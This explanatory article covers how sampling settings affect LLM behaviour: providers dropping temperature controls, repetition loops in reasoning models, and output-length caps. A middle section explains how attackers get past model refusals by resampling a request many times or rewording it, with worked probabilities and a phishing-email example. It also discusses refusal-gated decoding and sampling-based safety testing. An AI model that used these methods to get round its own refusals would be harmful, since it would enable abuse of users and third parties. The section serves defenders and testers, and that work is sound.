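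Anthropic narrowed its support for temperature in stages. It told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to set temperature or top-p, but not both. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an independent guide, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any value other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* supports that timing, since it places the removal of sampling parameters before Claude Opus 4.8. In it, Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k on the new models and warns that some values return an error.

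Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the shoe shop's request, still accepts a temperature of 0.2. Since November 2026 the model's text has carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies it as AI-generated, but Anthropic warns that the watermark might be missing when a request uses non-default sampling values such as this one.

### Rejected and ignored settings

If the shop switched to Claude Fable 5.1 and left the temperature at 0.2, the server would reject the setting and return an error instead of a reply, so the developer would discover the problem on the first test. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers' models, documents this error.

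An ignored setting is more dangerous because everything appears to work. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists defaults of 1.0 for temperature and 0.95 for top-p, and states that the service ignores custom values. With the invented logits for the return period, about 2,700 in 10,000 customers would hear "14 days" at Google's defaults, compared with about 67 in 10,000 at the temperature of 0.2 still shown in the shop's code. A capable model given the policy would probably favour "30" by much more than one point, so the real increase should be far smaller.

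A service can ignore a setting without returning an error, even if it rejects other settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature but returns an error for a custom frequency penalty, which discourages repeated tokens. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, tells developers that sampling parameters for Claude Opus 4.7 "will be ignored", so a request that sets them can fail when sent directly to Anthropic but succeed through OpenRouter.

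A developer can test whether a server applies temperature zero by sending the same open-ended request twenty times at that setting, such as a request for a short story about a shoe. If the setting works, most of the stories should open with the same words, even if rounding makes them diverge later. If the openings differ widely, the server is probably sampling at a higher temperature. A factual question is a poor test because the model may give the same answer at any temperature.

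### Reasons and objections

The providers' migration guides mostly explain how to remove the settings, with little on why. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* reports Anthropic's statement that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Google had similarly described replies at zero as "mostly deterministic" in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, and had separately warned that temperatures below 1.0 could make some Gemini models loop.

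Developers objected to both the change and its speed. The longest complaint, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes* on Google's developer forum, argues that support assistants need consistent replies, researchers need to state and repeat their settings, and safety researchers need to test models across a range of temperatures. It also asks for three to six months' notice of such changes. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer makes the same complaint about Anthropic's sudden switch and asks what should replace temperature zero.

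The forum post wrongly claims that Claude Opus 4.8 still offers full control, which contradicts Anthropic's guide, and wrongly treats temperature zero as a guarantee of reproducible output. Its objection still holds in a weaker form, because replies that match for dozens of tokens before diverging are much easier to test than replies sampled at a temperature of 1. Its point about safety research is stronger, because if the company fixes the temperature, nobody outside it can measure how a model behaves at other temperatures.

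### What providers suggest instead

Google advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules in the system instruction. A clear rule can help by widening the gap between the right token and the alternatives. At a temperature of 1, widening the gap from 1 to 5 has the same effect on the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities as lowering the temperature to 0.2. A wider gap also makes rounding errors less likely to change the output. But the model has to follow the rule. According to Anthropic's migration guide, the company's own tests found that a line asking Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above.

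Raising the reasoning effort may lead the model to rank the right answer first, which lowering the temperature can't do. But it doesn't make sampling less random, and the extra tokens count towards the output cap.

An output schema formally describes the shape a reply must take, such as a field that holds a whole number. Software can enforce it by blocking every token that would break the pattern. A schema that allowed only "30 days" and "not covered by the policy" would make "14 days" impossible, which no temperature above zero can do. The model could still choose the wrong permitted answer. If the shop needs the same words every time, it can store a reply that a person has checked and send it without calling the model.

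### Open-weight models

Developers can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so they can choose the sampler. Software such as SGLang also lets them set seeds and turn on a deterministic mode. One person who replied to the Google forum post had begun moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because it still accepts temperature and top-p.

A developer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can use only the settings that the company makes available. A developer who runs the model themselves must keep the weights, software version, number format and type of chip unchanged to reproduce old replies. Du and Khan tested a less demanding, partial remedy for changes in number format, which repeats the last step of the calculation at higher precision whenever the top two tokens have close scores. On one type of chip, it raised the share of exactly matching replies by 22 to 36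 percentage points and added about 4 per cent more delay, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more.

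## Does temperature change whether a model refuses a harmful request?

Raising the temperature makes a model's refusals less consistent, so it sometimes complies with requests it usually refuses and sometimes refuses requests it usually answers. Study results are mixed on whether this makes models more harmful on average. Rare failures matter more than the average when someone can keep trying, because they need only one compliant reply. Repeating the same request at a temperature of zero is nearly useless, but the person can still reword it.

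### Refusals and the sampling step

A model samples a refusal like any other reply, and the first few tokens largely determine the rest. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". If sampling produces a different opening, such as "Sure", the model continues from it and may comply.

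Suppose a customer asks the shoe shop's assistant for an email that would trick people into revealing their card details. Suppose also that only two first tokens are in contention, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant reply. For a blunt request, the refusal token's logit is 3.9 points higher. For a request with an innocent-sounding pretext, the compliant token's logit is 1 point higher. The softmax formula gives these chances of a compliant reply:

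| Temperature | Blunt request | Request with a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 88% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 73% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 62% |

A higher temperature moves the chance of compliance towards 50 per cent for both requests. This makes the model more likely to comply with the blunt request, which it usually refuses, and less likely to comply with the request with a pretext, which it usually answers. The average effect on safety therefore depends on how many requests are of each kind. Real replies can also mix compliance and refusal, since a model can begin to comply and then decline a sentence later.

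### The stability study

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often models change their decision about the same request. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 undisguised harmful prompts from two public collections. Each model answered every prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

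Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of replies that fall under the most common label:

`SSI = max_c(n_c) / N`

Here n_c is the number of replies with label c, and N is the total number of replies to that prompt. If a model refuses 17 times out of 20, partly complies twice and fully complies once, the index is 0.85. The index measures only consistency, so a model that complied with every harmful request would score 1.

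The mean index across the four models, calculated separately at each temperature, fell from 0.977 at a temperature of 0 to 0.942 at 1. The fall looks small because most prompts got the same label every time. The flip rate, which is the share of prompts with at least one change of label among the five replies, shows the change more clearly:

| Model | Flip rate at 0 | Flip rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|
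| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these flips come from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose five greedy replies were identical. Greedy replies can also differ because of rounding on the server. Many other flips are between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the flip rate over all 20 replies, averaged over the models, fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent.

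At a temperature of 1, the models' decisions were least stable and full compliance was lowest, at 3.0 per cent. Larsen suggests that replies at this temperature may have been less coherent and so failed to address the request, in which case the low figure would not mean the models were safer. This is plausible because Larsen had turned off top-p and top-k, which normally remove the least likely tokens. But Larsen did not measure coherence, and most models write readable text at a temperature of 1, which is an ordinary setting.

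I think the pretext column in the first table suggests another possible explanation. Some requests in the test often got compliant replies, especially requests for copyrighted text, at 45.9 per cent. A higher temperature could reduce compliance with such requests even if every reply were coherent. Reading a sample of the replies would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Reasoning models at higher temperatures

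Two studies of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, found that the models became less safe at higher temperatures. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled five replies to each harmful request and measured the share of requests for which all five were safe. For R1-7B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this share fell from 30 per cent to below 20 per cent as the temperature rose to 1.2.

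This measure can fall even when the average reply is no more dangerous. Suppose half of a model's replies are safe at every temperature. At zero, the five replies to each request are the same, so half of the requests can pass. If each reply instead had an independent, even chance of being safe, all five would be safe for only 3 per cent of requests. Jiang and colleagues also tracked the average share of safe replies and concluded that safety worsens with temperature, but the fall from 30 per cent is in the stricter measure, which requires all five replies to be safe.

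They found the opposite with the full-size DeepSeek-R1. It gave safe replies to 84.7 per cent of 310 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 93.7 per cent of its replies were safe at a temperature of 1. The second test used only 60 requests, so the comparison is rough.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small DeepSeek models trained with PreSafe, a method that teaches a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. The models generally complied with a larger share of harmful requests as temperature rose. The increase was sharpest above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a collection of requests disguised with tactics from real conversations. Top-p and top-k had milder effects.

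The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Models | Requests | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Four general models | Plain | Refusal, partial or full compliance |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two reasoning models | Plain and disguised | All five replies safe, including the reasoning |
| Chen and colleagues | Two reasoning models with added safety training | Plain and disguised | Share of harmful requests that get through |

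Reasoning models have more chances to sample something harmful, because they may generate thousands of tokens before the answer begins. *SafeChain* also scores the reasoning, so a reply can count as unsafe even if the final answer is a refusal. Disguised requests probably leave the model closer to the boundary between refusing and complying, where the same change in temperature has more effect. Larsen tested temperatures only up to 1.0, so the study cannot show what happens at 1.2.

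For reasoning models, switching off the reasoning can affect refusals far more than changing the temperature. When Chen and colleagues did this to the original 7-billion-parameter model, the share of plain harmful requests that got through fell from 70.9 to 3.1 per cent. Its score on competition mathematics problems also fell, from 50.0 to 19.3 per cent.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send the same request many times, each time in a new conversation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

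`P = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

At a temperature of 1, the blunt request in the first table has a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt. The chance of at least one success is 18 per cent in ten attempts and 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, in 100. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance is 0.04 per cent on each attempt and about 4 per cent over 100 attempts. Lowering the temperature is therefore an effective defence against someone who only repeats the same words.

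The formula uses the success rate for one particular request, so an average over many requests can mislead. If 2 per cent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is 2 per cent, but repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times still gives only a 2 per cent chance of success. Real collections of requests lie between this case and one in which every request has the same success rate.

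Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt, about 13 per cent of the total, in which at least one of the 20 replies fully complied. For half of these, getting a compliant reply would take no more than about two attempts on average. But with only 20 replies per prompt, the study would have missed most requests that succeed once in a thousand attempts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for those rare successes in a much larger experiment, reported in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plain harmful requests to five models and compared one greedy reply to each request with 10,000 replies sampled at a temperature of 1.

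| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge scored the replies, and even a small error rate matters at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in every 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests that received only harmless replies would appear to have a harmful one, so the last column could overstate the danger. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, since the same judge scored all five models and flagged far fewer requests for some of them.

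Even failures this rare matter to a large provider. Angell and colleagues point out that a service handling a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, would produce about one harmful reply a day.

### Rewording at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, an attacker who repeats a refused request will nearly always get another refusal, though rounding can cause small differences. The attacker can instead vary the replies by rewording the request, which changes the logits and may make a compliant token the most likely. If 2 per cent of rewordings would get a compliant reply at temperature zero, and the attempts are roughly independent, then 100 rewordings have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

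Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to disguise it, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, for example from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

A wording that gets past a refusal is also more useful to an attacker at a temperature of zero, because if it works once, it will usually keep working for everyone until the developer or provider changes something. At a temperature of 1, a wording that works 30 per cent of the time fails for most people who copy it.

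Developers often can't set the temperature to zero on the newest commercial models, and an attacker with a private copy of an open-weight model can raise it whenever they want.

### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep a model's greedy refusals while sampling its other replies at a high temperature. The software first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of openings the model uses for refusals. If the text no longer matches any opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching one, the software finishes the greedy reply and returns the refusal.

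They tested the method on seven models with 2,650 prompts, about half of which deserved a refusal. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9 per cent of the models' greedy refusals on average, and refusal-gated decoding preserved 98.3 per cent. The gain was larger over repeated attempts. This table shows how many greedily refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal in ten attempts:

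| Temperature | Ordinary sampling, range across models | Refusal-gated decoding, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2–17.2% | 1.3–9.6% |
| 2 | 14.5–38.2% | 1.5–11.9% |

Some of these replies were harmless, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts. The remaining failures mostly came from refusals with unusual openings, which the software did not recognise and so sampled again.

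For prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the method makes the typical reply 2.2 to 4.3 per cent slower. Generating a full greedy reply first and then checking it nearly doubles the time. A variant that predicts refusals from the model's internal activity adds at most 0.5 per cent.

The method also preserves mistaken refusals. At a temperature of 2, models using it answered up to 8.1 percentage points fewer of the harmless prompts than with ordinary sampling. The method offers no protection when the greedy reply already complies, so a user can still get round it by rewording the request. It also requires control of the sampling software, which a provider has but a developer using a commercial API normally lacks. For the shoe shop, which doesn't need a temperature of 2, keeping the temperature low is easier.

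### Testing with repeated samples

A safety test should sample each request many times, at the settings customers will get. A single greedy reply is weak evidence of how a system behaves at a temperature of 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* uses the term "concealed risk" for prompts that get a safe greedy reply but at least one harmful reply among eight samples. The models with the most safety training rarely failed under greedy decoding but had a large share of these prompts.

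Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These numbers are enough to estimate what the model usually does. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, one reply matched the majority label of five for 90.3 per cent of prompts, and three replies did so for 94.8 per cent. But if the model refuses four times and complies once, the majority label is "refusal", even though an attacker needs only one compliant reply.

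Finding rare failures takes far more samples. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)^n. A developer who sees no failures in 149 samples can be 95 per cent confident that the rate for that request is below 2 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 samples without a failure.

There are ways to reduce that number. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the change:

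`estimated risk = (1/k) × sum_i h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)`

Here k is the number of replies sampled from the unsafe version, and h(x_i) is 1 if reply x_i is harmful and 0 otherwise. The reply's probability is p(x_i) under the original model and q(x_i) under the unsafe one, so a harmful reply that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version has a weight of 1/100. With this method, the researchers could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The tester needs access to the model's internals, so the method suits providers and people who run open-weight models.

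Another approach is to extrapolate from fewer attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The measured rates after 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini were about 75 per cent for one automated attack and 93 per cent for another. The predictions became less accurate the further they went beyond the number of attempts observed.

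The shop's developer could write 20 versions of a harmful request and send each one 50 times. At 0.6 cents for a reply that reaches the 300-token cap, the output for all 1,000 replies would cost at most $6. The test should use the same model, temperature and system prompt as the live assistant. Larsen tested models without a system prompt, and any refusal instructions in the shop's prompt could change the results. The developer should record how many of the 20 versions produced at least one harmful reply, as well as the overall share of harmful replies, because a single wording that works half the time would add only 2.5 percentage points to that share.

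## Why do models sometimes fail to stop?

A model ends a reply only when the sampling step draws the end-of-sequence token. If that token stays improbable, the reply continues until an outside limit cuts it off. Developers lower the temperature to reduce errors, but doing so can make a reply less likely to end on its own. In one study, a small reasoning model running at temperature zero fell into a repetition loop in 76 per cent of its attempts at competition mathematics problems. Every reasoning model in the study looped less as the temperature rose.

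### The chance of ending

Suppose that the end-of-sequence token has the same probability h at every step. A reply of exactly n tokens, counting the end token, needs n − 1 continuations and then one end:

`P(length = n) = (1 − h)^(n − 1) × h`

The average length under this formula is 1/h, which is 500 tokens when h is 0.002 and 100,000 tokens when h is 0.00001. Individual replies vary widely, and with h at 0.002 about 5 per cent would run past 1,500 tokens.

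In a real reply, h, the probability of the end token, changes from one token to the next. It should be almost zero after "You can return unworn boots within", because the sentence is unfinished. After a full stop that completes the answer, a well-trained model usually makes the end token the most likely one. Runaway generation happens when the model never completes its answer, or completes it and still gives the end token a low probability.

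### How cooling delays the end

Suppose that the shoe shop's assistant has answered the question and only two tokens are in contention at each step. At a temperature of 1, the end token has a probability of 0.10 and a token that continues the reply has 0.90, so the continuation is 9 times as likely. Temperature raises that ratio to the power 1/T, which gives an average wait of 1 + 9^(1/T) steps:

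| Temperature | Chance of ending at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4 steps |
| 1 | 10% | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 82 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.0017% | about 59,000 steps |
| 0 | 0% | endless |

Greedy decoding never picks the end token while it ranks second. If the end token ranks first, lowering the temperature makes the reply more likely to stop. A 90 per cent chance of ending at a temperature of 1 rises to 98.8 per cent at 0.5, and greedy decoding ends the reply at once.

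Top-p sampling can also remove the end token. With a threshold of 0.9, the continuation in this example reaches the threshold on its own, so the software discards the end token at every step, even at a temperature of 1.

### Decoding that may never end

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that four common decoding methods (greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and beam search) can produce an endless reply even from a model that gives endless replies a probability of zero. Beam search extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable ones.

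All four decoding methods exclude some tokens at each step. If the end token's probability never falls below some fixed minimum, sampling from the whole vocabulary must end eventually, because the chance that the text is still going shrinks towards zero with each step. Methods that exclude tokens lose this guarantee because they may exclude the end token. Welleck and colleagues constructed a model that always ranks the end token last, so a method that excludes even one token at each step never selects it.

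The guarantee for full sampling has little practical value because a model with h at 0.00001 satisfies it and still writes 100,000 tokens on average. The proof shows only that such a model can exist, so the researchers tested real ones. They further trained a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages greedily. After 500 tokens, 37.91 per cent of the continuations had not ended. Some might have ended later, but the original passages were rarely that long.

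They then changed the model so that the end token's probability rose at every step. All the continuations ended within 500 tokens, but the model became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

### Repetition loops

Many endless replies repeat themselves. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that each time a phrase appears in the text, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, including random ones.

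This feedback can turn a small slip into a loop. Suppose the shop's assistant has just repeated its offer of further help. If the chance of another repeat stays at 50 per cent, it will repeat the offer once more on average. If earlier repeats have raised that chance to 99 per cent, the average is 99 more times.

Holtzman and colleagues had a larger version of GPT-2 write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

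| Method | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
| Human text, for comparison | 0.28% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 1 | 0.22% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-k with 40 tokens | 0.78% |
| Top-k with 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |

Unrestricted sampling avoided loops but often produced incoherent text. The researchers proposed top-p sampling to address both problems. With a threshold of 0.95, 0.36 per cent of the passages it produced were repetitive.

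They doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting each word, but people avoid stating the obvious. The most probable text is therefore duller and more repetitive than anything a person would write. Later work gave more weight to the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that loops correlate strongly with repetition in the training text. They greatly reduced the loops by blocking some of the model's attention to repeated words during training.

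Loops became less severe as chat models grew and their training data improved. They returned with reasoning models, whose training texts contain a lot of backtracking and rechecking.

### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each model attempted each problem 20 times at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to about 30,000 tokens per attempt. A reply counted as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. These are the results for two families at temperature zero:

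| Model | Parameters | Replies that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, OpenThinker3's teacher | 32 billion | 4% |

OpenThinker3 learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning. Difficulty also mattered, with the smallest OpenThinker3 looping on 51 per cent of its attempts at hard problems and 13 per cent of its attempts at easy ones.

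Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated a line about producing it in plain text. This resembles the two-token example, in which the task is complete but a continuation is still more likely than the end token.

The evidence on model size seems to conflict. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no significant link between size and looping. They tested models on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that they designed to provoke loops, and separated loops that repeat statements from loops that repeat digits. Their results for the Qwen3 family suggest an explanation:

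| Model | Statement loops | Digit loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

Statement loops became rarer as the models grew, while digit loops became more common, so the total barely changed. The AIME problems need less long arithmetic than LoopBench, which asks for square roots and divisions to as many as 500 digits. That may be why model size made a clear difference in the AIME study but not in the LoopBench study.

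Two other sources also suggest that larger models stop more reliably on ordinary tasks. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ran seven small reasoning models on programming problems with greedy decoding. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones used up their 32,000 tokens before answering less often. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), 4-billion-parameter Qwen models often reasoned indefinitely, while larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

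Commercial models also looped on LoopBench, though less often than most open ones. With reasoning on, the rate was 4.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither looped on the two standard sets of hard questions that Duan and colleagues used for comparison. Both models date from 2025, so these figures may not apply to their successors.

Some runaway reasoning never repeats itself. In *One Byte, One Token*, a 2026 paper on a model that writes single bytes instead of tokens, about half of the runaway replies were loops, and the other half kept reconsidering the problem in new words. Twist and colleagues found a loop in 94 per cent of the runs that used up the allowance while still reasoning. Their detector looked only for exact repetition, so it would have missed a model that kept rephrasing the same point.

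### Why a model repeats a step

Pipis and colleagues explain some loops as a kind of risk aversion. Suppose a model's training examples move forward 70 per cent of the time at some point in a problem and go back to the start 30 per cent of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but moving forward requires choosing the right one of five steps. The model can't tell these steps apart, so it gives each a probability of 14 per cent. Going back, at 30 per cent, is now the most likely single choice, even though most of the training examples moved forward.

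The softmax formula shows how cooling affects this choice:

| Temperature | Chance of going back | Average number of returns before moving forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0 | 100% | endless |

The calculation assumes that earlier returns do not change the probabilities. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial path-finding task of this kind, and it looped at low temperature. Raising the temperature reduced the looping, but the model still hadn't learned which path was right. When the training examples also explored wrong paths, the model's replies at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

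A similar pattern appeared in a real reply. The smallest OpenThinker3 model was working on a problem about pairs of letters and kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the reply off just before the final loop and had both this model and QwQ-32B continue it greedily, five times each. OpenThinker3 looped every time, whereas QwQ-32B made progress every time. At a temperature of 0.7, only 1 of 50 continuations by OpenThinker3 contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of 50 by QwQ-32B. A higher temperature can get the smaller model out of the loop, but its next step is still unlikely to be useful.

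A second kind of loop comes from repeating a mistake. In another problem, OpenThinker3 reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same error several more times. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with an artificial task in which several choices were equally good. The trained model slightly preferred some of them and kept the same preferences each time it returned to the choice, so greedy decoding kept taking the same path. Accuracy was 44 per cent with greedy decoding and about 99 per cent at higher temperatures, because the model's errors were small enough for a little randomness to correct them almost entirely.

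### Google's warning and users' reports

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks, and advises developers to delete low settings from existing code. The guide gives no loop rates, so developers can't tell from it how risky a setting of 0.7 is. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom temperatures, so a low setting left in the code can't cause these problems on that model.

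Some developers have reported such loops. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user says that 3 to 5 per cent of their requests looped until they used up their limit of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The requests were programming problems, sent at a temperature of 0.0 with high reasoning. In one case, the model kept checking its solution against one number after another, and the service then returned part of the unfinished reasoning as if it were the answer.

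The user did not compare temperatures, so their report can't show that the setting of zero caused the loops. One person who replied tried and failed to reproduce the problem, but other users in the thread described similar loops.

### Fewer errors or fewer loops

Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce one kind of failure and increase another. At a temperature of 0.2, the shop's assistant is much less likely to sample the wrong number of days than at 1, but if the end token is only the second most likely token after the answer, the assistant also takes far longer to stop.

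An ordinary chat model is unlikely to fail to stop when giving a short factual reply. Once it has answered, it usually gives the end token the highest probability, in which case lowering the temperature makes the reply end more reliably. The five chat models that Duan and colleagues tested produced statement loops in at most 2.9 per cent of replies, even on problems chosen to cause them.

A low temperature can fail to reduce a reasoning model's errors on hard problems, because a reply that loops until it reaches the output cap contains no answer and counts as wrong. Duan and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced loops, but digit loops persisted even at a temperature of 1. They also warn that high temperatures often make reasoning less accurate. The provider's default is a sensible starting point, and a developer who wants to go lower should count unfinished replies as well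 as wrong ones.

### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty discourages loops without changing the temperature. It lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the reply. One common form, often called a frequency penalty, subtracts a fixed amount for each appearance:

`new z_i = z_i − a × c_i`

Here z_i is the token's logit, c_i is the number of times the token has appeared, and a is the penalty the developer chooses. Suppose each token in a loop has a logit 10 points higher than the end token's, and the penalty is 0.5. Once each token has appeared 20 times, the penalty has cancelled that lead, unless the repetition has widened it.

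The penalty also applies to necessary repetition. Suppose a customer asks for the return periods for boots, trainers, sandals and slippers, which are all 30 days. "30" starts with a logit of 4 and "14" with a logit of 3. By the time the assistant reaches slippers, "30" has appeared three times and its logit has fallen to 2.5. At a temperature of 0.2, the assistant has a 92 per cent chance of writing "14". The penalty, which is meant to prevent runaway generation, makes a factual error likely, and the low temperature makes it more likely still. A competent model would start with a larger lead for "30", but a long enough list could still eliminate that lead.

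Computer code and tables have the same problem, because they must repeat the same brackets, names and separators. In a long reply, the penalty can also make the model stop too early. It lowers the logits of common words and full stops but leaves the end token's logit unchanged, since that token hasn't appeared yet.

Repetition penalties work less well when a model repeats ideas in different words. Duan and colleagues found that a model began to repeat ideas before it repeated wording. A penalty on individual tokens may only push the model towards new words for the same idea. Pipis and colleagues used no repetition penalty, so we can't tell from their loop rates how much one would help.

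Developers can also ask for shorter reasoning in the prompt, but the results vary by model. Twist and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to consider a few key aspects of each programming task briefly instead of working step by step. The share of runs that used up the token allowance before answering fell from 21.4 to 3.6 per cent, with similar accuracy. The same instruction lowered accuracy by at least 17 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, which had rarely run out of tokens without it. All four instructions they tried made the problem worse for OpenReason-7B, an Nvidia model.

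## What does a cap on output length guarantee?

An output cap guarantees that one response will contain no more than a set number of tokens, whatever the user asks for or the model has already written. This also limits the cost of that output. The cap doesn't make the model write a shorter answer or limit how many responses someone can request. In one set of automated attacks meant to prolong output, a small model reached a cap of 16,384 tokens in 46 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent without the attack.

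### How the cap works

The server counts the tokens in a reply and ends the reply when it reaches the cap, regardless of why the model is still writing. A customer's message cannot change the cap.

The guarantee covers one response, so the count starts again from zero when the customer sends another message. The cap is also only a maximum, so a cap of 4,000 tokens doesn't reserve room for 4,000. The input and the reply share the model's context window, and a very long input can fill most of it. If the window fills up before the reply reaches the cap, the reply ends early, and Anthropic gives this case its own stop reason, "model_context_window_exceeded".

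### What a capped response can cost

The output of one response can cost at most the cap multiplied by the price per token. In July 2026, Google charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which can write up to 64,000 tokens in one response. At that price, the limits are:

| Cap in tokens | One response | 200 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $0.00225 | $0.45 |
| 1,000 | $0.0075 | $1.50 |
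| 64,000 | $0.48 | $96 |

The last column matters most for agents. In an agent, a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web search or a look-up in the shop's order records. Anthropic describes a cycle in which the model calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. Each step is a new call with its own cap, so an agent that makes 200 calls, each capped at 1,000 tokens, can still cost $1.50 in output.

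Input can cost far more than that, because the software usually resends the whole history with every call. If the first call contains s tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history, then n calls send:

`total input = n × s + a × n × (n − 1) / 2`

Suppose the first call contains 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of output and 500 tokens of tool results. Over 200 calls the software sends 30.25 million input tokens, which cost $45.38 at Google's price of $1.50 per million. Halving the output cap to 500 tokens would reduce the input cost to $30.45. Halving the number of calls instead would reduce it to $11.44, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

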